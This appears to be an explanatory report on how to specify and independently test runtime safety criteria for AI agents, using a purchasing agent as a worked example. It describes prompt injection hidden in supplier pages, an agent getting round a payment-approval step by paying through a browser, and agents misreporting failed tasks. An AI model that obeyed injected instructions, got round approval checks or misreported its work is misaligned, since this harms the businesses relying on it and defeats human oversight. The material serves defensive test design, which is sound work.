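# Independent testing of runtime safety criteria in deployed AI agents

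## What runtime safety criteria and independent evidence are

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks over several steps. Companies use agents to browse websites, edit files, update customer records and place orders. Because an agent acts on the world, its safety depends partly on what it does while running, such as waiting for approval before a large payment or stopping when someone tells it to. A runtime safety criterion is a testable safety condition that an agent or its safeguards must meet during a run. Evidence about a criterion is independent when the party that designs, runs and judges the test did not build the agent and does not gain from a pass.

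### An agent is more than its model

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed scheme for rating agents by the evidence behind their safeguards, describes an agent as a control loop around such a model. The loop plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its surroundings and determines when to stop. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, supplies the prompts, passes the model's requests to the tools, stores memory, retries failed steps and applies any limits the developer built in.

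A company might give its staff an agent for ordering supplies, with a rule that any order above $500 needs a manager's approval. An employee asks for forty office chairs. The harness sends the model the request, the buying rules and a list of tools (a supplier search, a web browser and a payment function). The model returns a call to the supplier search, and the harness executes it and adds the results to the model's next input. After a few more rounds, the model returns a call to the payment function. The harness can hold that call until a manager approves it or send the money at once. The model's output is the same in both cases. If the model picked a fraudulent supplier, holding the call lets a manager reject the order in half a minute, while sending the money at once loses the company the price of forty chairs.

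*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 agents it examined run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, yet the agents vary a good deal in what they do without asking. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval at checkout. Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds by itself once the user gives it a task. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without it.

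A safety test of the model leaves much of the agent unexamined. It may show that the model usually refuses to help with fraud, but not whether a payment waits for a manager's approval, because the testers had neither a payment function nor a manager. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. They also point out that control over an agent is often split between a platform company, which cannot foresee every use a business will make of its agent builder, and the business, which cannot inspect the underlying model.

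A tester therefore examines a configuration, meaning the exact model version, prompts, harness, tools, permissions and safeguards. A change to any of them can invalidate an earlier result, even if neither the developer nor the buyer made the change. Naik and colleagues list unannounced changes by a model provider among the failures that agents introduced.

### Five examples of runtime safety criteria

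The same scheme covers 40 capabilities of a well-built agent. Five of them are safety behaviours that a release must demonstrate in actual runs to earn more than two of the scheme's seven "stripes". These five are good first examples of runtime safety criteria.

- Bounded runs: a run cannot continue without limit in steps, time or spending. If a supplier's website keeps returning an error, the purchasing agent gives up at some point instead of retrying all night.
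- Approval before consequential actions: an action with effects in the real world waits for a person's approval, or some other constraint keeps a mistake from doing serious harm. A low spending cap may be enough for pens, while the chairs wait for the manager.
- Separation of untrusted input from instructions: text from outside, such as web pages, documents and tool results, reaches the model as data and not as orders. A supplier could hide a line in a product page that tells the agent to buy only from that supplier. The name for this attack is prompt injection.
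- Isolated code execution: code and commands that the agent generates run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which they cannot reach the host computer. This matters if the purchasing agent writes small scripts to compare price lists.
- Reported failures: the agent handles errors or reports them and never hides them. If the payment fails after the supplier has confirmed the order, the employee should not get a message that the chairs are on their way.

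The list is incomplete. For example, the ability to pause or stop a run from outside is a separate capability in the scheme. Some criteria also apply only to certain agents. Naik and colleagues apply code isolation only to agents that run code.

None of the five criteria concerns how well the agent shops. Most published tests of agents measure success at tasks, but a high score is little evidence of control over how the agent uses its tools. An agent that finds the best price 99 times out of 100 can still send every payment without approval.

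If a developer tries to meet the approval criterion by writing "ask before paying" into the agent's prompt, the model may not follow the instruction. The scheme gives a safeguard that exists only in a prompt at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. The same limit applies to a safeguard that the underlying software offers but that is switched off in the release. The scheme separately grades the evidence that a safeguard works, with documentation near the bottom and independent testing at the top.

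Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agent repositories, using only code and documentation. Seventeen releases earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other twelve had too little evidence to determine a level. No release could have gone higher, because the scheme reserves the upper levels for behaviour observed in runs, so these results are weak evidence of the repositories' quality. The scheme is also new. Its authors all work at one company, Algen.AI, and they set the thresholds by their own judgement and have not yet validated the levels. Their distinction between documentation and observed behaviour does not depend on these numbers, however, because it takes a run to show that a payment actually waits at an approval step described in a document.

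### Who checks, and what they do

Other industries already have a vocabulary for checking things against requirements, and much of it carries over to agents. In ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard with the number ISO/IEC 17000, conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object fulfils stated requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a system, a person or a whole organisation, and the demonstration can turn out negative. The standard distinguishes three kinds of party by their relation to the object:

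- A first party provides the object. For the purchasing agent this is the developer. A consultant who tests the agent on the developer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, even though the consultant belongs to another company.
- A second party has a user's interest in the object, as the company that wants to buy the agent does. ISO also places consumer organisations here, and regulators that protect consumers and the public.
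- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A testing laboratory can be one.

These labels describe the testing activity and its circumstances, so the same laboratory can do third-party work in March and first-party work in April if a developer controls the April tests.

ISO also distinguishes independence (freedom from another party's control or authority) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). A laboratory that the developer doesn't control may still favour a pass because it wants another contract from the developer. This is a reason to ask what the tester gains from a pass as well as who controls it. Judged on both points, a buyer's own test can count as independent, although ISO classes it as second-party work.

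Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory submits 200 orders above $500 to the purchasing agent and counts the payments that go out without approval. Inspection is an examination that can rely on professional judgement, as when an engineer reads the harness code to look for a route to the payment function that bypasses the manager. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object meets the requirements, usually based on earlier tests, inspections or audits. A scheme owner sets the requirements and rules by developing and maintaining a scheme, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents.

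In accreditation, an accreditation body examines a laboratory or certifier and attests that it is fit to do its work, without examining the products it checks. Self-certification is a developer's own declaration that its system meets stated criteria, whether or not tests support the declaration. Some laws accept self-certification.

### Why a management-system certificate is not a test of an agent

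A vendor asked about safety may present a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. An AI management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation develops and uses AI. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, such standards focus primarily on organisational practices and processes, whereas the European Union's AI Act is aimed at individual AI systems.

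The assurance behind such a certificate can be thorough. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, gave the certifier BSI its first accreditation for this standard. Such accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* sets out the requirements for certifiers in the United States, including ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that audit AI management systems.

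The accreditation body assesses the certifier, and the certifier audits the developer's management system. The certifier checks, for example, that the developer has a procedure for assessing the risks of each release and that its staff follow it. An auditor may well read test reports, but the certificate does not depend on anyone ordering forty chairs through the purchasing agent and checking whether the payment waits for approval. A company with good procedures can therefore ship a release in which the approval step fails for orders in a foreign currency, and the step can work in a release from a company with no certificate.

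The certificate still has some value, because a developer that assesses risks and keeps records is probably more likely to find and fix the currency fault. But it is evidence about the developer's habits, so a buyer who needs to know about the approval step has to get other evidence.

Buyers seem to get compliance documents far more often than test results. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, but published internal safety results for only 5. They report that companies selling agent platforms to businesses tend to define safety through compliance and data security, and seldom through evaluations of the agent.

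### How little developers disclose

The Index is the most detailed public record of what developers disclose about deployed agents. It gathered 95 initial candidates with the help of language-model searches and compared them with existing lists of agents. A candidate had to meet all four criteria of agency: it works with little oversight, pursues a goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, can change its environment, and can handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to show impact in at least one way, such as 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer worth $1 billion or more. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without engineering skill.

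Twelve chat applications, five browser agents and thirteen business platforms met these conditions. The selection favours prominent products and leaves out agents for a single domain, such as one that only makes purchases.

For each of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields, eight of them about safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists these as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. The share of fields without public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with some information in all eight fields.

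A system card is the document in which a developer reports safety evaluations. Only four agents had their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Any evaluations that other developers published mostly tested the underlying model.

Third-party testing was about as rare. The authors found no information about it for 23 of the 30 agents, and they list three with documented testing: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. They do not explain the remaining four. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of them, since an outside firm tested its security but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. At most 7 of the 30 agents, including all four of these, had any public sign of third-party testing.

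Some fields relate directly to runtime criteria. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously had none. Nine had documented sandboxing or a similar form of isolation.

These are counts of what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no tests of their own. When they asked developers for corrections, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A developer with an empty field may have tested its agent carefully and kept the results private, but a buyer without access to those results can't easily tell it from a developer that did no such testing.

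The counts also describe 2025. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* dates the data to 31 December of that year, and no 2026 edition appears to be out. Newer figures exist for neighbouring questions:

- The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released up to mid-September 2026. As The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports, 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model. This count concerns models and not agents.
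- Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, collected 59 public reports of agents that took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 12% of the incidents came with the exact model and version, so in most cases an outsider could not even identify the configuration that failed.
- Gray Swan, an AI safety company, now publishes independent tests of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its results for prompt injection, which range from 2.3% of cases for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a Nemotron model from Nvidia.

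Of these, Gray Swan's results come closest to independent evidence on a runtime criterion, and the scores differ enough between models to matter when choosing one. But the scores are for models alone, and an agent's safety also depends on its harness. A harness that blocks the payment function while the agent reads web pages could make a weak model fairly safe to use, and a poorly designed harness could cancel out a strong model's advantage.

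### What to settle before commissioning a test

A relying party, meaning a buyer, insurer, regulator or user who bases a decision on the evidence, will therefore often find no published test of the agent. Whoever commissions a test has to settle the following questions. It helps to take them in order because, for example, a tester cannot choose scenarios before knowing which criteria apply.

1. What exactly must hold, in words that a run could prove false?
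2. Which criteria apply to this configuration, and which situations does each one govern?
3. Who will do the testing, who pays them, and what access will the developer give them?
4. Which scenarios will the tester use, in what environment, and which of them has the developer never seen?
5. How many runs does a pass require, and how many failures are too many?
6. What must the report contain, and which later changes to the agent make it out of date?
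7. How much do the results add to what the developer already declares about its own system?
8. Which risks will remain unmeasured, and can the relying party accept them?

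## Stating a criterion so that it can be tested

A safety policy for AI agents often begins as a broad sentence. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI, for example, requires agencies to test their agents, which includes "ensuring actions performed by agents are compliant and safe". Two testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the agent met this requirement, because the requirement doesn't define "compliant" or "safe". The addendum also tells agencies to check that agents stay within their pre-defined constraints and access controls, which is easier to test if someone has written the constraints down.

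Research benchmarks have the same gap. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. Of these, 61% stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe. The remaining 15% had verifiable requirements, meaning that someone with the rule and a record of the agent's actions can establish whether the agent complied. One such rule forbids an airline's agent from helping once the passenger has flown any part of the trip. All the benchmarks with verifiable requirements were for agents with a fixed range of tasks and tools. A purchasing agent also has a fixed range of tasks and tools, so its buyer can reasonably expect to write verifiable criteria for it.

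### From a policy sentence to a test

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) works through the case of a company's purchasing agent that searches catalogues, compares quotes and drafts orders. A person must approve purchases above EUR 5,000, a figure Koch chose for illustration. This report's own purchasing agent example follows Koch's case from here on, so its approval limit changes from $500 to EUR 5,000.

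Suppose the company's policy reads: "The agent seeks human approval for large purchases." A tester asks the agent to buy office furniture for EUR 8,000, sees it send an approval request to the manager and records a pass. The agent would pass even if it paid the supplier one second later without waiting for the answer, because the policy only requires it to seek approval. The word "large" is also open to interpretation.

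A testable version has six parts:

- Triggering event: the model returns a call to the payment function.
- Condition: the purchase costs more than EUR 5,000, including tax and delivery, and no authorised manager has approved this supplier, these items and this amount. Several orders for the same request count as one purchase.
- Observable effect: no money leaves the company's account before approval. After approval, one payment of the approved amount goes to the approved supplier.
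- Pass threshold: no unapproved payment occurs in any run, and every approved purchase goes through.
- Record: the payment system's own log, and an approval record with the manager's identity, the supplier, the items, the amount and the time.
- Person responsible: the head of purchasing, who sets the limit and decides on exceptions.

The first two parts resemble a rule in *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that software enforces on agents. Each rule has a trigger event, conditions to check when the event occurs, and an action to enforce. The tester's choice of event matters. If the trigger were an employee's request for more than EUR 5,000 of goods, the test would miss an agent that receives a request for EUR 4,500 of chairs and then chooses a more expensive model. Using the payment call as the trigger catches both cases. Counting several orders as one purchase stops the agent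 from buying EUR 8,000 of furniture in two orders of EUR 4,000.

The pass threshold includes approved purchases because an agent that never pays anyone also makes no unapproved payments. Benchmark designers have overlooked this. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In many of these tasks the agent was supposed to refuse a request, and the scoring checked only that the database had not changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a run with no actions still passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

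The record needs as much care as the threshold. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, describe a purchasing agent that waits for approval properly but stores the approval without the approver's identity or the state of the order at that moment. The purchase may have been perfectly proper, yet nobody can demonstrate this afterwards. They propose a minimum set of evidence for any action that changes something outside the agent:

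- the identity and authority under which the agent acted
- the version of the policy and the decision it produced
- the state of the relevant data at that moment, such as the version of the supplier list
- the exact action, with its recipient and amount
- the approval, override or exception, if there was one
- a reference in the outside system, such as the order number
- a link to the full record of the run

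With this set, a tester can compare what the manager approved with what the agent bought.

### The layered translation method

A company may have to start from something much broader than a rule about purchases, such as a management standard's requirement that access be "authorized and auditable". Koch's layered translation method turns such requirements into specific controls, separating the goal from the mechanism that serves it and from the evidence that the mechanism worked. Koch uses the term "runtime guardrail" only for mechanisms that intervene during a run, for example by blocking or delaying an action.

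The method has five steps:

1. Extract the objective from the standard or policy. In the purchasing case, one objective is that only approved suppliers may receive orders.
2. Rewrite the objective as a control tuple, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The agent (a, the actor) creates a purchase order (x, the action) against a supplier record (r, the resource). The supplier must be on the approved list (φ, the precondition). Software allows or denies the order (δ, the decision) and signs a record of what it decided (ε, the evidence). The purchasing department owns the rule (o, the owner).
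3. Score how well software could enforce the rule during a run. Koch's rubric considers whether prevention has to come before the action, whether software can observe the relevant facts in time, how definite the rule is, how much human judgement it needs, how hard a mistake is to undo, and how clearly a log would show the outcome. The supplier rule scores high.
4. Assign the control to one or more of four layers: governance, design, runtime and assurance. Assurance covers audits, monitoring and incident reviews. The supplier rule belongs to two layers, because the developer can limit which supplier directory the agent sees and the harness can check the supplier's ID before each order. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.
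5. Specify the evidence and the owner. The tuple already has places for both, and at this point they become a particular log and a particular person or department.

The tuple specifies what a control should do, so it has no field for a pass threshold. The tester has to add one and a way to observe the effect outside the agent.

Koch warns that translating a broad requirement into a testable criterion can narrow it into a misleading rule. The company may want to buy only from trustworthy suppliers but end up with a criterion that checks them against an approved list nobody has updated for two years. An agent that follows the list passes the test even if it buys from a supplier that has since been caught cheating. Keeping the original sentence next to the criterion helps because a reviewer can then compare them. Koch demonstrates the method on one invented case and leaves trials on real deployments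 to future work, so the method has little support so far beyond its logic.

### The ODTA test

Koch and Wellbrock reduce the scoring step to four yes-or-no questions, which they call the ODTA test:

- Observability (O): can someone or something observe the event before or at the moment of the action?
- Decidability (D): is the rule definite enough to automate without unacceptable ambiguity?
- Timeliness (T): can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
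- Attestability (A): if enforcement is imperfect, can someone still reconstruct what happened from logs, signatures or similar records?

They express the placement of a requirement in two logical conditions:

- Candidate for runtime enforcement: O ∧ D ∧ T
- Audit first: A ∧ ¬(O ∧ D ∧ T)

A requirement is a candidate for runtime enforcement if the first three answers are yes. If any of them is no but good records exist, an audit after the event is more suitable. Requirements whose meaning people dispute need human judgement. If the company can neither observe the relevant facts during the run nor reconstruct them later, it has to rely on design choices, such as which vendor it uses or which systems the agent can reach.

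The requirement for approval of payments above EUR 5,000 meets all four conditions. The harness detects the payment call before any money moves, the amount is a number, a short delay rarely ruins a furniture order, and the approval leaves a record.

The criterion "Supplier ranking should remain fair" is not decidable. One manager may think it fair to favour a local supplier over a cheaper foreign one, and another may not, so the harness has no definite rule to apply before an order. Fairness is also hard to judge from a single order, whereas a year of orders might show that small suppliers never win. The company can review the ranking formula before release and audit the orders periodically. It can also test narrower claims in runs, such as whether a supplier's rank changes when only its name changes, but an agent could pass that test and still rank suppliers unfairly for other reasons.

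Koch and Wellbrock argue that forcing an unsuitable requirement into a runtime rule can do harm. In one of their examples, a crude rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company legitimately needs in an emergency.

Software can automatically enforce many explicit rules. Hong and colleagues examined the stated requirements in three benchmarks and judged that fixed software checks could enforce 74% of them. Of these enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the contents of a tool call. When enforceable requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks. The enforceable share is probably lower in an ordinary company policy, because these benchmarks already had definite rules. Koch and Wellbrock have not yet checked whether different people give the same answers to the four questions.

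The ODTA test concerns where to place a control, and a tester can sometimes check more than a live control can. For example, a harness may be unable to tell whether the agent's summary of an order is true, but a tester who deliberately made the payment fail can compare the summary with what happened.

### Eight criteria for the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent has eight candidate criteria. Which of them apply depends on its configuration.

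1. Approved suppliers only: the agent places no order with a supplier that is missing from the approved list when the order goes out.
2. Human approval above EUR 5,000: no payment above the limit leaves before a manager approves it.
3. No action on instructions in supplier content: text in a web page, quote or catalogue never causes an order, payment or message that the employee did not ask for.
4. A step and spending limit: the run ends when it reaches a set number of steps or a set cost.
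5. A working stop command: once an authorised person stops a run, the agent starts no further actions.
6. Reported tool failures: the employee learns which parts of the task the agent completed and which it did not.
7. Sandboxed code execution: code that the agent writes cannot read the host computer's secrets, write outside its own workspace or open a network connection.
8. Limits on delegation to other agents: when the agent hands work to another agent, it sets the task, the authority that goes with it and the point at which the other agent must refer back. It can also account for what the other agent did.

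Small differences in wording decide whether some of these criteria catch real faults. The first criterion refers to the list of approved suppliers at the time of the order because Koch and Wellbrock describe an agent that relies on an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved supplier. A check at the start of the run would miss this.

Naik and colleagues had to tighten the wording of their criterion for instructions in outside content. Their first version rated an agent adequate if it passed outside text to the model as data, separate from its instructions. But the model may still follow a malicious instruction that it receives as data, such as one in a supplier's page. To be rated adequate under the revised version, an agent must either get approval for consequential actions after it has read outside text or take only those on a list fixed beforehand.

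They made a similar change for reported failures. The earlier wording, roughly "errors are raised, logged or returned", would pass an agent that writes "payment timed out" in a developer's log and never tells the employee. Under the revised wording, logging alone is inadequate, and the caller or user must learn what the agent did and did not do. Written out in full for the purchasing agent, the criterion could be:

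- Triggering event: a tool call returns an error, times out or produces malformed output.
- Condition: the failure leaves part of the task undone or its outcome unknown. If a retry succeeds, the agent has nothing to report.
- Observable effect: the employee receives a message that says what the agent completed, what it did not complete and what it cannot confirm. The message agrees with the actual state of the supplier and payment systems.
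- Pass threshold: the message is accurate in every run, over at least ten injected failures that include errors, timeouts and malformed outputs.
- Record: the tester's list of injected failures, the messages to the employee, and the logs of the supplier and payment systems.
- Person responsible: the manager of the purchasing system, who has to get faults corrected.

The figure of ten comes from Naik and colleagues. The category of unconfirmed outcomes matters for timeouts because a payment can go through even if the reply never arrives. If the agent reports such a payment as failed, the employee may pay twice.

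### Presence, operation and effect

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a process from the US standards institute for managing security and privacy risks, assessors determine whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. They check all three because a safeguard can be in place without working, or work as intended without preventing the harm.

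An inspector can establish that the approval step is present by finding it in the harness code and the configuration. A tester can establish that it operates by submitting an EUR 8,000 order and confirming that the payment call waits for the manager. The effect is that no unapproved payment above the limit leaves the company by any route.

In an example from Naik and colleagues, the approval step is present in the code but does not operate, because a setting switches it off in production. The approval step could also operate without having its intended effect of stopping unapproved payments. If the agent has a web browser and the company's saved card details, it can pay on the supplier's website without calling the payment function. The earlier criterion would miss this payment because its trigger is the payment function. The trigger has to cover every route by which the agent can spend money,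 and the tester has to check the bank account as well as the harness log.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, measured the difference between whether a guardrail runs and whether it works. Their system runs a guardrail inside a protected area of a computer's hardware, which signs a statement about the exact code that ran, so a user can verify that the guardrail was active for a particular response. They simulated a developer tampering with the guardrail code, the signed statement or the response, and verification caught all 210 attempts.

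The guardrail itself was much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tried, detected only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of chat examples. A user could therefore have sound proof that the guardrail ran and still receive almost half of the unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Their figure is for chat content and doesn't measure how well a guardrail would catch bad purchases.

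A criterion should describe an effect that a tester can observe, because this also catches failures through routes that the developer did not think of. Checks that a safeguard is present and working are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. Sometimes they are the only checks a tester can run, for example when the buyer won't allow any test near its real bank account.

### An example of criteria written for checking

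Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is an open specification for security systems that intercept an agent's actions before they reach its tools. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out nine requirements, each with a verification step. The compliance company Vanta gave the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance in April 2026 (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). The Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* working group now develops it.

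The specification has two conformance levels. AARM Core consists of six mandatory requirements, R1 to R6. AARM Extended adds three recommended ones, R7 to R9.

| Requirement | Level | Verification, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| R1: interception before execution | Core | Set a rule that denies an action, submit a matching action, and confirm that it does not run and that a denial record appears |
| R2: memory of the session | Core | Run several actions and confirm that the policy software receives the earlier ones as context |
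| R3: evaluation against policy and the user's intent | Core | Set a policy for each class of action and confirm that the system evaluates each correctly |
| R4: five possible decisions (allow, deny, modify, ask a person, defer) | Core | Trigger each decision and confirm that the system carries it out |
| R5: signed records | Core | Produce records for different decisions and check their fields and signatures |
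| R6: identity | Core | Submit actions from different people and sessions and confirm that the records attribute them correctly |
| R7: detection of drift from the request | Extended | Run actions that move away from the request and confirm that the system escalates or defers |
| R8: export of event data | Extended | Connect a security monitoring system and confirm that events arrive in the right format |
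| R9: least privilege | Extended | Submit a read operation and confirm that its credential cannot write |

R1 is the clearest model for writing a criterion because its verification step contains a trigger, an expected effect and a record. R1 also forbids any mode in which actions skip the policy check, but the verification step does not include switching off the policy software. A system that lets every payment through while that software is down could pass, so a tester should add that case.

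R3 and R7 are harder to check because they depend on what the user meant. Errico lists the reliable inference of intent as an open problem. For R7, the specification suggests converting the original request r₀ and the current action aₙ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and measuring the distance between them:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

A larger distance suggests that the agent has strayed from its task. Each deployment sets its own threshold for raising an alarm, so two conforming systems may respond very differently to the same run. A buyer who relies on R7 needs to know the threshold and how often it detects real deviations.

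Under AARM's *Conformance Requirements*, an applicant completes the testing protocol, runs the system in production and submits its evidence, then receives a conformance report within 14 days. The verification steps mainly establish that the security system works as specified. They do not establish that its policies suit a particular company, so the purchasing agent could still pay EUR 8,000 without approval under a conforming system if nobody had entered the EUR 5,000 limit.

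## Deciding which criteria apply and showing that they are covered

The purchasing agent's eight criteria are only candidates, and a tester needs to know which of them apply before choosing scenarios. A criterion is applicable if its hazard can arise given the agent's tools, permissions, data and users. Naik and colleagues follow this rule when they require limits on delegation only for systems with several agents. The work has four steps:

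1. List the agent's tools, permissions, data, users and input routes.
2. Derive from this inventory what could go wrong.
3. Mark each criterion as applicable or not, with a reason that the tester checks.
4. Map every applicable criterion to tests.

### From an inventory to a list of hazards

The tester should take the inventory from the running configuration, because a product description may be out of date. The harness log, for example, shows which tools the model can call. For permissions, Koch names three useful records: the access rights issued with the agent's credentials, the access logs and the log of denied actions. The purchasing agent's inventory could look like this:

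- Tools: a supplier search, a web browser, an order function, a payment function and a messaging function.
- Permissions: the agent can read catalogues and contracts, place orders and pay from one company account.
- Data: the approved supplier list, prices, contracts and delivery addresses.
- Users: employees who request goods and managers who approve purchases.
- Input routes: the employee's request, and five routes for untrusted text. These are web pages, quotes, catalogue entries, messages from suppliers, and notes that the agent stored in earlier runs. The notes belong here because the agent may have copied a supplier's text into them.

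The tester derives the hazards by asking what harm each action could do and which inputs could trigger it. Because the agent can make payments and receives messages from suppliers, a supplier could persuade it to pay a false invoice. A faulty website could cause the agent to retry endlessly in its browser.

Every hazard should have a criterion, but sometimes none exists yet. The purchasing agent reads contracts and writes to suppliers, so it could reveal one supplier's prices to a competitor. The eight criteria cover such a leak only if text from outside caused it. The company has to add a ninth criterion or knowingly accept the risk.

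Software can do part of this work when an agent's code declares its structure. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes a program that reads the code of a multi-agent system and draws a graph showing which agents exist, which tools each one may or may not use, and which agents can hand work to which others. Each of these facts becomes an obligation the tests must meet. For example, a small airline customer-service system has 13 obligations, which come from three agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden ones and four possible handovers. The ten systems in the study had 403 obligations in total.

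The program works only from what someone has declared. If nobody has specified whether an agent may use a certain tool, the program creates no obligation, and therefore no test, for that pair. A tester who relies on such a graph still has to look for missing rules.

### The statement of applicability

Management standards already have a document for the third step, called the statement of applicability. It is required by ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management, and by ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), a national edition identical to the international text, defines the statement as a record of all necessary controls, with a justification for including or excluding controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk.

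Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs. It then compares these with a reference list in the standard's Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary controls. The list is not exhaustive, so the organisation may have to add controls of its own. It may exclude a control if the risk assessment found it unnecessary or if no outside rule requires it. Starting from the risks makes sense for agents too, because a tester who starts from a standard list of criteria is unlikely to notice a hazard that is not on the list.

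ISO/IEC 27001 also requires the statement of applicability to show whether the organisation has implemented each necessary control. *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*, a guide by the consultancy High Table, quotes this rule from the 2022 edition, and ISACA's *Making the SoA an Information Security Governance Tool* quotes the same rule from the 2013 edition. The corresponding clause of ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention implementation.

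Neither standard asks the statement to show that a control works in a particular product. A record for testing an agent therefore needs two additions: what the tester found when checking the reason, and which tests cover the criterion. For the purchasing agent, which runs no code and delegates nothing, the record could be:

| Criterion | Applies? | What the tester found | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
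| 1. Approved suppliers only | Yes | The agent can place orders | Orders from listed, unlisted and recently removed suppliers |
| 2. Human approval above EUR 5,000 | Yes | The agent can pay from a company account | Purchases just below and above the limit, and purchases split into several orders |
| 3. No action on instructions in supplier content | Yes | Untrusted text reaches the model by five routes | Hidden instructions to order, pay or send a message |
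| 4. A step and spending limit | Yes | The harness keeps calling the model until the task ends | A supplier website that always returns an error |
| 5. A working stop command | Yes | Runs continue while nobody is watching | A stop command in the middle of an order |
| 6. Reported tool failures | Yes | Every tool can fail or time out | Injected errors, timeouts and malformed outputs |
| 7. Sandboxed code execution | No | No tool runs code, and the harness gives the model no other way to run it | None |
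| 8. Limits on delegation | No | The code contains no handover, and none of the tools is itself an agent | None |

Six of the eight criteria apply. To rule out the last two, the tester had to read the harness code and confirm that the hazards were absent.

### Why the developer should not settle the scope alone

The developer knows the agent best, so a tester should ask for its inventory and its view of which criteria apply. But the developer also benefits from a short list, because the agent cannot fail a criterion that has been excluded. The management standards offer limited protection against this. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system and can use its own risk assessment to justify an exclusion. AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents, also lets the vendor define the scope.

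According to the consultancy High Table, a company can get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with very few of the controls in the standard's Annex A. High Table also says the statement of applicability is the document people request most after the certificate. This makes sense, because people can't tell from the certificate alone which controls the company left out.

An exclusion can hide a risk even if the developer is honest. In some of the systems that Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied, one agent calls another through a function that presents the second agent as an ordinary tool. In others, program code restarts the run with a different agent, and the researchers had to add these transfers to the graph themselves. A developer who looks only for declared handovers could miss both kinds of transfer and sincerely report that an agent delegates nothing. Similarly, a price-comparison tool might run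 short scripts internally even though its description mentions only prices.

A developer can also narrow the scope by choosing what to submit. If it sends the tester a version of the purchasing agent without the web browser, any criterion about hidden instructions in web pages no longer applies. The results look better and may all be correct, but they describe a version that no customer uses.

A sensible division of labour is for the developer to propose exclusions, the tester to check them and the relying party to accept them in writing. This should all happen before the tests begin, because excluding a criterion after the results are in is an easy way to remove a failure.

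### Four possible results

Each criterion should end up with one of four results:

- Passed: the tester ran the planned tests, and the agent met the pass threshold.
- Failed: the tester ran tests, and the agent did not meet the threshold.
- Undetermined: the criterion applies, but the tester could not check it or could not get enough evidence.
- Not applicable: the hazard cannot arise in this configuration, and the tester has verified the reason.

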